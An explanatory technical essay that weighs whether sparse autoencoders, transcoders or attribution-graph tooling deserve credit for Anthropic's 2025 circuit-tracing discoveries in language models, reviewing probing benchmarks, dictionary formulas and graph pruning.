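# Crediting sparse autoencoders with findings made by transcoders and attribution graphs

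## Background: sparse autoencoders, their poor task results and the circuit discoveries cited for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by studying its internal workings. One of its most popular tools for language models is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into units that people can often name. In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods mostly did as well or better. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic worked out, in unusual detail, how a language model computes some of its answers, using tools related to sparse autoencoders. A defender of sparse autoencoders can cite that work as a success for the approach, but it is not obvious how much credit sparse autoencoders deserve for it.

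### Transformers, features and circuits

Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and output one new token at a time. Each token position has a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers wrote. This description became standard after Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Within each layer, attention moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately with neurons, which each take a weighted sum of their inputs and respond according to its size. The numbers these parts produce on a given text are the model's activations.

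The obvious way to explain such a network is neuron by neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, tried this on an image classifier and found many neurons with a clear function, such as detecting curves or dog heads. They also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons, which they call polysemantic, make the network's connections very hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. The problem is worse in large language models, where neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare.

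The leading explanation is superposition. A model benefits from representing more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons, as a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). When the concepts in the synthetic training data were sparse, meaning that few of them occurred together, the networks represented more concepts than they had dimensions. Overlapping directions rarely interfere with each other if most concepts are absent most of the time, and the network can tolerate the interference that remains. However, a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the directions a network learns need not line up with its neurons, even if it has more dimensions than it needs.

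Olah and colleagues used "feature" for a meaningful direction of this sort, and "circuit" for a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Finding a circuit therefore requires a way to pick out features and a way to work out how they act on one another.

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train on the activations at one point in another model. It describes each activation vector with a few active units out of many thousands, then rebuilds the vector from those units alone. It needs no labelled examples, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. The basic idea comes from decades of earlier work on sparse coding (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). By mid-2024, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters.

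In this line of work, "feature" means one unit of the trained autoencoder (some papers say "latent"). Such a unit often fires on a recognisable concept, but it may not match anything the underlying model uses, which causes much of the trouble described below. The same is true of the autoencoder's close relatives, especially the transcoders that Anthropic used in 2025. "Sparse dictionary" is a convenient name for the whole family.

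### Poor results on practical tasks

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't directly check whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. They can instead test whether it helps with a task people already care about. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported such a test, in which the task was to detect from a model's activations whether the user is asking for something harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. The team expected a probe restricted to a few sparse-autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training set.

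They trained the probes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, an open chat model from Google. The 4,046 training prompts mixed harmful requests and harmless instructions. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are wrappers designed to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a nasty sentence. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

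The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single sparse-autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. A probe on around 20 features could, and it classified new prompts of the same kind almost perfectly, but it did worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap. Part of the loss seems to come from the reconstruction itself. On the unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe trained on the original autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the real activations, compared with 0.002 or less on familiar data.

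One finding favored sparse autoencoders. A strongly predictive feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. They cleaned the data before running the comparison, so a sparse autoencoder probably contributed to the linear probes' near-perfect score.

Smith and colleagues announced that they were deprioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders for the time being. Besides this experiment, they cited negative results from other groups on unlearning and steering, and the general difficulty of finding a convincing task on which sparse autoencoders beat other methods. They also said that sparse autoencoders were not useless and that they would keep using them for exploratory work.

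Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, so their result depends less on the choice of any one task. The questions included whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. They measured what a practitioner would gain from having sparse autoencoders available. For each dataset they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on activations from Gemma 2 9B, picked the best one on validation data, and recorded its score on a separate test set. Then they added sparse-autoencoder probes to the pool and repeated the steps. With plentiful, balanced data, a sparse-autoencoder probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score went down slightly.

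They had partly expected this, because a small set of meaningful features should help most when data are scarce or messy. They therefore cut the training sets to as few as two examples and skewed the balance between the classes, but sparse autoencoders brought no average gain at any setting. They also compared one sparse-autoencoder probe with logistic regression on mislabelled training data and on shifted test data. The probe had no advantage with mislabelled data and often did worse on shifted data. One feature that seemed to stand for "living room" detected the phrase in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French translations of the same prompts because it does not fire on the French phrase at all.

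Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into why an earlier Anthropic study had found a slight edge for sparse-autoencoder probes. Sparse-autoencoder probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the probes could use every token in the prompt, but fell to 8.7% once the baselines could too, so much of the apparent advantage came from weak baselines. Another exception was a standard grammar dataset with many wrong labels. On the mislabelled sentences, a single sparse-autoencoder feature judged grammar considerably better than logistic regression did, although logistic regression could also find the labelling errors.

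Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a comment under the DeepMind post that these probing results are rather weak evidence about sparse autoencoders as such. Even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts, with nothing missing, might give probes that generalise no better than ordinary ones. He thinks the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that they are no longer sure that even an optimal sparse autoencoder should do better. A member of the team replied to Marks that harmful intent is a concept people need, and that a clear gap in performance still suggests the autoencoder failed to isolate it. Both points seem right, so the probing studies are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to build classifiers, but weaker evidence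 about whether their features are the right ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) address that second matter directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They built artificial activations whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point combined about 20 of them. To help the autoencoders, they gave each one exactly 3,200 units and a target of 20 active at a time. They tried four leading architectures, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

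In the more realistic version of the test, some true features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four architectures reached an explained variance (the share of variation in the data captured by the reconstruction) of about 0.71. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another architecture recovered only 3 out of 3,200 with an explained variance of about 0.67. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right features. But TopK is also a sparse autoencoder, and its near-perfect recovery in the easier case is evidence against the claim that the method cannot work in principle.

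For real language models, where the true features are unknown, the same group trained ordinary sparse autoencoders next to handicapped ones. In the most telling variant, the direction belonging to each feature started at random and could never move far from its starting point. These handicapped versions came close to the fully trained ones on the usual measures:

| Measure | Handicapped | Fully trained |
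|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison does not show that random directions are as good as learned ones. "Never far" allowed a turn of up to about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of more than two thousand dimensions. When the directions were completely frozen, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. The comparison does undermine the usual scores, because they barely separate a lightly adjusted random dictionary from a properly trained one. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders as a paradigm. They did not run the checks on transcoders and do not claim that the numbers would carry over.

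### The circuit discoveries and four candidates for credit

On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a method for mapping the steps behind a single output of a language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. It reported, among other things, that the model internally represents "Texas" when it names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, that it often selects a rhyming word before writing the line, and that it has circuitry for distinguishing familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

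People had hoped to get results like these from sparse autoencoders. The results could be used to answer the critics by arguing that sparse autoencoders are meant for discovery, so probing was the wrong test. Lindsey and colleagues write that a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. To defend sparse autoencoders by that standard, one has to show that they were among the tools used to make these discoveries.

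The circuit findings are easy to mistake for sparse autoencoder results. Smith and colleagues count transcoders among "SAE based techniques" (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder). Simon Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduced the two papers as a follow-up to the research behind Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic amplified a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one commenter wrote that sparse autoencoders were still underperforming relative to the field's investment, and counted that day's progress on cross-layer transcoders in this assessment. Another welcomed the new papers as a sign that sparse autoencoders could be useful for generating hypotheses, but specifically praised the graph pruning and better tooling, neither of which is a sparse autoencoder.

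Ameisen and colleagues extracted their features with "a variant of transcoders rather than SAEs" because this let them analyse how features act directly on one another. They add that the same procedure could use other components instead of their transcoder, even the model's own MLP neurons, and still give useful insights. If so, some of the credit may belong to the procedure, regardless of which dictionary it uses.

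That leaves four candidates for the credit. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it reads. A per-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and predicts that MLP's output, so it can replace a step of the model's computation. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder, the kind Anthropic used, reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graph machinery covers everything researchers do once they have a trained dictionary. They hold parts of the model fixed for one prompt, compute how strongly each feature acts on the others, prune the graph to a readable size, explore it in an interactive interface, group similar features by hand, and intervene on the original model to check the result.

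## What sparse autoencoders, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders each compute

All three dictionaries have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a vector of activations into a long list of feature activations, most of which are zero. The decoder assigns a direction to each feature and adds up these directions, each scaled by its feature's activation. The dictionaries differ in which vector goes into the encoder and which vector the decoder's sum should match.

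### The three formulas

Take the MLP in one layer of a language model. Let $x$ be the vector that enters it and $y$ the vector that comes out. A sparse autoencoder for the MLP's output computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, y + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The list $z$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}$ is the reconstruction of $y$. Each row of $W_{enc}$ is one feature's encoder vector, which determines when the feature fires. The matching column of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training minimises the loss

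$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Without the second term, an autoencoder with two features per dimension could copy any vector exactly, using one for positive values and one for negative values, and would find no structure. Researchers also train autoencoders on other activations, such as the residual stream, and that vector then replaces $y$ in the formulas.

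A per-layer transcoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

and minimises the same loss. The only change is that the encoder reads $x$ instead of $y$. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the first detailed study of transcoders, write that the two differ only in their training objective. They describe transcoders as a variant of sparse autoencoders, which other researchers had already proposed under the names "predicting future activations" and "MLP stretchers" without exploring the idea in detail.

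Because of that one-letter difference, a transcoder can replace the MLP, whereas an autoencoder for the MLP's output needs the MLP to run first. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes transcoders as "functional replacement" methods, which extend reconstruction from a model's activations to the computation of one of its parts.

Published dictionaries also differ in how they enforce sparsity. Some use the penalty above, while others keep only the $k$ largest feature activations (the TopK rule) or drop every activation below a threshold (JumpReLU). Autoencoders and transcoders can use any of these methods.

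A cross-layer transcoder covers all the MLPs of a model at once. Number the layers from 1 to $L$, and let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream going into the MLP at layer $\ell$. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, which leaves out the constant offsets,

$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, z^{k}$$

The encoder works as in a per-layer transcoder, but each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The estimate for layer 5 is therefore a sum of contributions from features at layers 1 to 5. The loss is

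$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ into one long vector, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off, so the penalty comes closer to counting the active features than to adding up their activations. The length of the decoder vectors is in the formula because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

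The extra decoder vectors make a cross-layer transcoder larger and increase the compute needed to train it. With the same number of features, it has as many encoder parameters as a full set of per-layer transcoders, but roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters. Anthropic's 18-layer research model has MLPs in 17 layers, so a cross-layer transcoder for it needs 153 blocks of decoder weights, compared with 17 for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,844 hours. Smaller models take less time. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training these dictionaries, reports about five hours on eight H100s for GPT-2 and about seventeen and a half for Llama 3.2 1B,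 with an explained variance of about 0.75 in both cases. Ameisen and colleagues found, however, that cross-layer transcoders did at least as well as per-layer ones for the same training compute, because they need fewer features in total.

Cross-layer transcoders have extra decoders because models often repeat operations across layers. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a piece of information would fade in relative terms if later layers did not amplify it. Per-layer transcoders represent each round of amplification with a separate feature, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent all of them with one. However, the extra decoders also let it skip steps that matter. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model of logical functions, where the cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step computation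 with a sum of single-step ones and still matched the model's behaviour.

### Why the training target matters for circuits

To trace a circuit through an MLP with autoencoders, a researcher needs one autoencoder before the MLP and one after it. Between them lie the MLP's thousands of neurons, which each switch on or off depending on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example of the resulting problem. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP helps activate some feature after it. The researcher still wouldn't know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires when the later one doesn't.

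The same problem shows up in the mathematics. A common way to measure the effect of an earlier feature on a later one is to multiply the earlier feature's activation $z$ by the gradient, the rate at which the later activation $z'$ changes with it:

$$z \cdot \frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z \cdot \frac{\partial z'}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor runs through the MLP's neurons, so it changes from one input to the next. With transcoders, the direct effect of feature $i$ on feature $j$ in a later layer at the same token is

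$$z_i \, (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of the earlier feature and $e_j$ the encoder vector of the later one. Only $z_i$ depends on the input. The product in brackets is a fixed weight, which a researcher can calculate from the dictionaries without running the model on any text.

For example, a small MLP could take two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and output their absolute difference $|a-b|$ by summing two neurons, ReLU$(a-b)$ and ReLU$(b-a)$. An autoencoder trained on this output could have a single feature that copies it. A transcoder could have two features, with encoder vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, that each write to the output with weight 1.

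| Input (a, b) | MLP output | Autoencoder feature | Gradient of that feature with respect to a | First transcoder feature | Second transcoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The autoencoder feature has the same activation in both rows, but the edge from $a$ switches from +1 to −1, and you can't tell why from the autoencoder. The edge averages to zero over the two inputs, which makes $a$ appear to have no effect. The transcoder's weights are the same in both rows, so $a$ always pushes the first feature up and the second one down. Only the active feature changes, and you can see from the weights that the MLP computes an absolute difference.

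The two descriptions also make different predictions about interventions. When $a$ is lowered to 0 from the starting point (3, 1), the true output falls from 2 to 1. The gradient of +1 predicts that it will fall by 3, to −1. The transcoder gives the right answer because the input to its first feature falls to −1, which turns that feature off, and the input to its second rises to 1, which turns that feature on.

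Ameisen and colleagues write that, for circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders are "suboptimal because they decompose representations rather than computations". "Suboptimal" is about the right word. A researcher can still draw an attribution graph with autoencoder features, because the graph describes only one prompt and the gradient of +1 is correct at (3, 1) and for small changes around it. But each edge that crosses an MLP is a local approximation, so it is weak evidence about other prompts or large interventions.

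Dunefsky and colleagues showed how much one can learn from fixed weights in a test on GPT-2 small. They picked a random transcoder feature in layer 8 and tried to work out what it does without reading any text that activates it. They could see which earlier features contributed to it on a given prompt, but had to infer what those features meant from the weights, for instance by calculating which words in the vocabulary would activate them most. They found that the current token was a semicolon and that the tokens before it activated features for an opening bracket, for surnames and for years such as 1973. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations, then looked at the text and found that it did. They tested only one feature this way, but because they committed to an answer before looking, they could not have fitted their explanation to the text.

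In the toy example, the transcoder reveals nothing that you couldn't read off the original model, because its two features are the MLP's two neurons, with the same input and output weights. A transcoder adds something only when the neurons themselves are hard to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model has to continue with a later year, and the MLP in layer 10 is important for this. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance on the task, while many more neurons were needed to do equally well. One feature they tested raised the probability of all years equally, which made performance drop sharply until they removed it.

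In other cases the transcoder seems to learn features that resemble the MLP's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests how small changes to the input alter the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder, using six transcoders that Google released for its Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the features that resemble single neurons matched the MLP's behaviour about as well as the complete transcoder did, while the MLP's own neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher (1 would be a perfect match). The remaining features accounted for only about 0.1. This measure covers only small changes, but the result fits with Ameisen and colleagues' remark that one could build attribution graphs from neurons. Transcoders may owe some of their advantage in circuit work to having the form of an MLP, whatever features they learn.

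A fixed weight also describes the transcoder, and the MLP may work differently. Suppose the training data for the toy MLP contained only the two inputs in the table. A transcoder with a single feature, whose encoder vector is (½, ½), would output 2 on both and have no reconstruction error, although it computes an average instead of a difference. At (2, 2) it would still output 2, where the MLP outputs 0. Researchers at Anthropic studied a related absolute-value problem in a Transformer Circuits Thread post and concluded that transcoders can and do diverge from the mechanism they replace. They add that the divergence is limited because each transcoder replaces only one step of the model and must produce the right result after that step.

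### Which dictionary has the better features?

A transcoder could be convenient for tracing circuits but have worse features than an autoencoder, because predicting an MLP's output is harder than copying it. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the MLP output and transcoders on the same MLP, with a range of sparsity penalties. They then replaced the MLP output with each one's output and measured how much worse the language model became at predicting the next token. At a given level of sparsity, transcoders did as well as autoencoders or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, so better-tuned autoencoders might have caught up.

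Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, ran a more closely matched comparison on FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. The blocks they studied process text and image in separate streams, each with its own MLP. They chose an early, a middle and a late block, and for each stream trained three transcoders and three autoencoders at different levels of sparsity. The architecture and training setup were identical, so only the target differed. In all six configurations, the transcoders' reconstruction error was comparable or modestly lower at the same sparsity. This rules out a large penalty for switching to transcoders, at least in this model, but gives no reason to think their features are much better.

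Reconstruction accuracy doesn't show whether people can understand the features. To test that, Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 random autoencoder features from the same layer of Pythia 410M, and judged each one from the texts that activated it most, without knowing where it came from. This time they used an autoencoder for the MLP's input, so that both encoders read the same vector. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable, a difference that could easily be chance. But 16 of the interpretable autoencoder features seemed to fire on a single token whatever the context, compared with only 6 of the transcoder features. That leaves 35 transcoder features and 22 autoencoder features that seemed to respond to more than a particular token.

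Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a clearer difference with an automated method. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 text snippets that activate a feature and wrote a description of it. The same model then used the description to decide whether the feature fires on new snippets (detection) and whether highlighted words are the ones that activate it (fuzzing). It also tried to predict the strength of the activations (simulation). Besides ordinary transcoders, Paulo and colleagues tested skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to the estimated output, so that the sparse features don't have to represent the simple linear part of the computation. These are the results for Pythia 160M with 32 active features per token:

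| Measure | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing accuracy | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Detection accuracy | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Simulation score | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Increase in the model's loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

The ordinary transcoder had much more interpretable features than the autoencoder but damaged the model slightly more when it replaced the MLP. With 64 active features the damage was almost twice as large, 1.46% against 0.79%, contrary to what Dunefsky and colleagues had found. The skip transcoder did better on every row. It also had higher interpretability scores and a smaller increase in loss than the autoencoder on Pythia 410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, although its fuzzing score was only about four points higher on Gemma. Paulo and colleagues did not train ordinary transcoders on these larger models, so the results there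 don't separate the effect of the new target from that of the linear path. The clearest evidence that the target alone makes features easier to describe therefore comes from the smallest model.

Transcoders share some weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Skip transcoders scored about the same as autoencoders in tests that use a few features as a classifier, with a small advantage in later layers, so switching to transcoders probably would not have changed the probing results of Kantamneni and colleagues much. Both kinds of transcoder were also about as prone as autoencoders to absorption, in which a specific feature, such as one for the word "lion", stops a general feature, such as "starts with L", from firing where it should. Paulo and colleagues comment that transcoders only change the autoencoder's objective, which can't make its training more efficient.

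These studies have no true features to compare against. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a transformer whose MLPs have known features by design. On any input, each MLP switches on a few of 8,192 units and adds up their output vectors. Sparse autoencoders assume data of this kind, and one with 8,192 features could represent the true output vectors perfectly. Yet the transcoder did better on every measure, with three different ways of enforcing sparsity and with either 4 or 16 active features. This is probably because several sparse codes can reconstruct the output fairly well, but the transcoder also has to match which inputs switch each feature on, which rules out many of the wrong codes. However, the test suits transcoders unusually well because its MLPs have the same form as a transcoder. Real MLPs are not sparse in this way, so we can't tell from this result how large the advantage is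 in an ordinary language model.

Together, the comparisons make a fairly good case that transcoders lose little or no feature quality relative to autoencoders, and that their features are often easier to describe. They do not show that transcoders are better for discovering circuits. Shi and colleagues point out that a claim about the network's computation needs an intervention and a measured change in behaviour, however well words describe a feature. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to reconstruct circuits better because of their lower error, but ran no circuit experiments. Dunefsky and colleagues did trace circuits, but their study of the year task compared transcoder features with neurons, not with autoencoder features.

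Mazur and colleagues come closest to testing whether circuit information is useful in practice. Their image model tends to draw objects in their usual colour even when the prompt asks for another, so a prompt for a white stop sign produces a red one. They suppressed a feature for red together with three companion features, and varied only how they chose the companions. Choosing them from an attribution graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images, and choosing the features most often active alongside the red one gave it in 76.7%. That difference was not statistically significant. There was a larger difference in how often the intervention destroyed the object, which happened in 13.8% of images with the graph method and 21.7% with the co-activation method. One could also use co-activation to choose autoencoder features, but every feature here came from a transcoder, so the experiment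 compares two ways of choosing features from a single dictionary.

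## What the attribution graph, pruning and interventions add

A transcoder has a fixed weight between every pair of features in different layers, but it is hard to identify circuits from these weights alone. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that makes their 18-layer research model say the name of a game. Many led to features that were hard to interpret or had nothing obvious to do with games. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly all of them have some weight between them, including pairs that never fire on the same text. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens.

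An attribution graph avoids most of this problem by covering one prompt at a time. Only about a hundred features per token are active, and the connections between all the others drop out. The remaining graph is still far too large to read, and most of the work described below goes into shrinking and checking it. To divide the credit, we need to know which of these steps depend on a transcoder, which would work with any sparse dictionary, and which need no dictionary at all.

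### Building a graph for one prompt

Researchers first build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's features for the original model's MLPs. With Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of a set of test prompts. This is too inaccurate for studying the original, partly because errors in early layers grow in later ones.

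Researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the denominators it uses to rescale the residual stream, and hold both fixed at those values. They also record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate, and add it back as a constant at every layer and token. The replacement model's outputs then match the original's exactly, but only on this prompt. The match isn't evidence that the transcoder is good, because adding the errors back would make even a random transcoder match.

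The only nonlinearity left is the threshold that each feature applies to its own input. That input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors, and each contribution is an edge in the attribution graph. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$E_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J^{\ell}\, e_t$$

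Here $z_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The Jacobian $J^{\ell}$ maps a vector written at the source's token and layer $\ell$ to its effect at the target's token and layer. The path through the residual stream alone gives the product of decoder and encoder vectors from the previous section. The rest comes from paths through attention heads, which carry information between tokens in proportion to the frozen attention pattern. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term.

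In practice, the program can compute the edges without writing out $J^{\ell}$. It starts from the target's encoder vector and runs a backward pass through the original model, treating MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants (a "stop-gradient"). It then takes the dot product of the gradient at each earlier node with the vector that node writes. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used this procedure on five Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. It took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest, with 14 billion parameters.

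These two steps need units that bridge the MLP to give exact edges, as transcoder features do and sparse-autoencoder features do not. The MLP's own neurons also qualify, and keeping all of them avoids reconstruction error. *ADAG* (2026) computes attribution edges between neurons this way, with results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) say they based their open-source library on transcoder circuits rather than autoencoder circuits because transcoders give more accurate edges.

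Neither step requires a cross-layer transcoder. The PyPI page for the *circuit-tracer* library lists both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and users switch between them by changing one argument.

### Influence, scores and pruning

An edge measures only a direct effect, while a feature can also matter through a long chain of other features. To capture this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Let $A$ be the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source. $A^2$ then contains the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The indirect influence matrix adds them up:

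$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series has finitely many terms because the graph has no loops. The output's row of $B$ contains each node's total influence on the output. If the graph has several outputs, the method averages their rows, weighted by the model's probability for each.

Suppose the output receives 0.75 of its input from a feature $f$ and 0.25 from an error node. The feature receives 0.8 from a token and 0.2 from another error node.

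| Node | Calculation | Influence on the output | Share of the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature $f$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 43% | 43% |
| Token | 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.60 | 34% | 77% |
| Error node feeding the output | 0.25 | 0.25 | 14% | 91% |
| Error node feeding $f$ | 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.15 | 9% | 100% |

The influences add up to 1.75 because $f$ passes on influence that starts elsewhere. The token and the two error nodes are the only places where influence starts, and theirs adds up to 1. The replacement score is the token's part of this, 0.60. The completeness score takes each node that has inputs, finds the share of those inputs that comes from features or tokens, and averages the shares, weighted by each node's influence. The output has a share of 0.75 and a weight of 1, and the feature has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 0.75:

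$$\frac{1 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.75} \approx 0.77$$

The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit. The replacement score gives no credit for the path from the lower error node through $f$, because the path starts in an error. The completeness score gives credit for the path's second half, the edge from $f$ to the output. The scores in this example are close to those of a real graph that Ameisen and colleagues made with a cross-layer transcoder, for a sentence about contacting patent examiners by telephone. That graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80.

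Both scores can be computed for any dictionary that leaves errors, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies them to graphs built on autoencoders. But scores from different sources may not be comparable. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the website Neuronpedia uses the same two names for versions that credit only the features a user has grouped.

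High scores also don't mean that anyone understands the graph. A graph of all of a model's neurons would have no error nodes and would score perfectly on both measures, but it would be unreadable. Low scores are more informative, because they show where an explanation stops. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

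Pruning uses the same influence values. The published algorithm sorts the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down while the running total stays within a threshold. In the small graph, a threshold of 80% keeps the feature and the token, which together reach 77%, and drops both error nodes. Hanna and Ameisen describe a slightly different rule, which keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold. That rule would also keep the error node feeding the output, for a total of 91%. In a graph with thousands of nodes, the difference is negligible.

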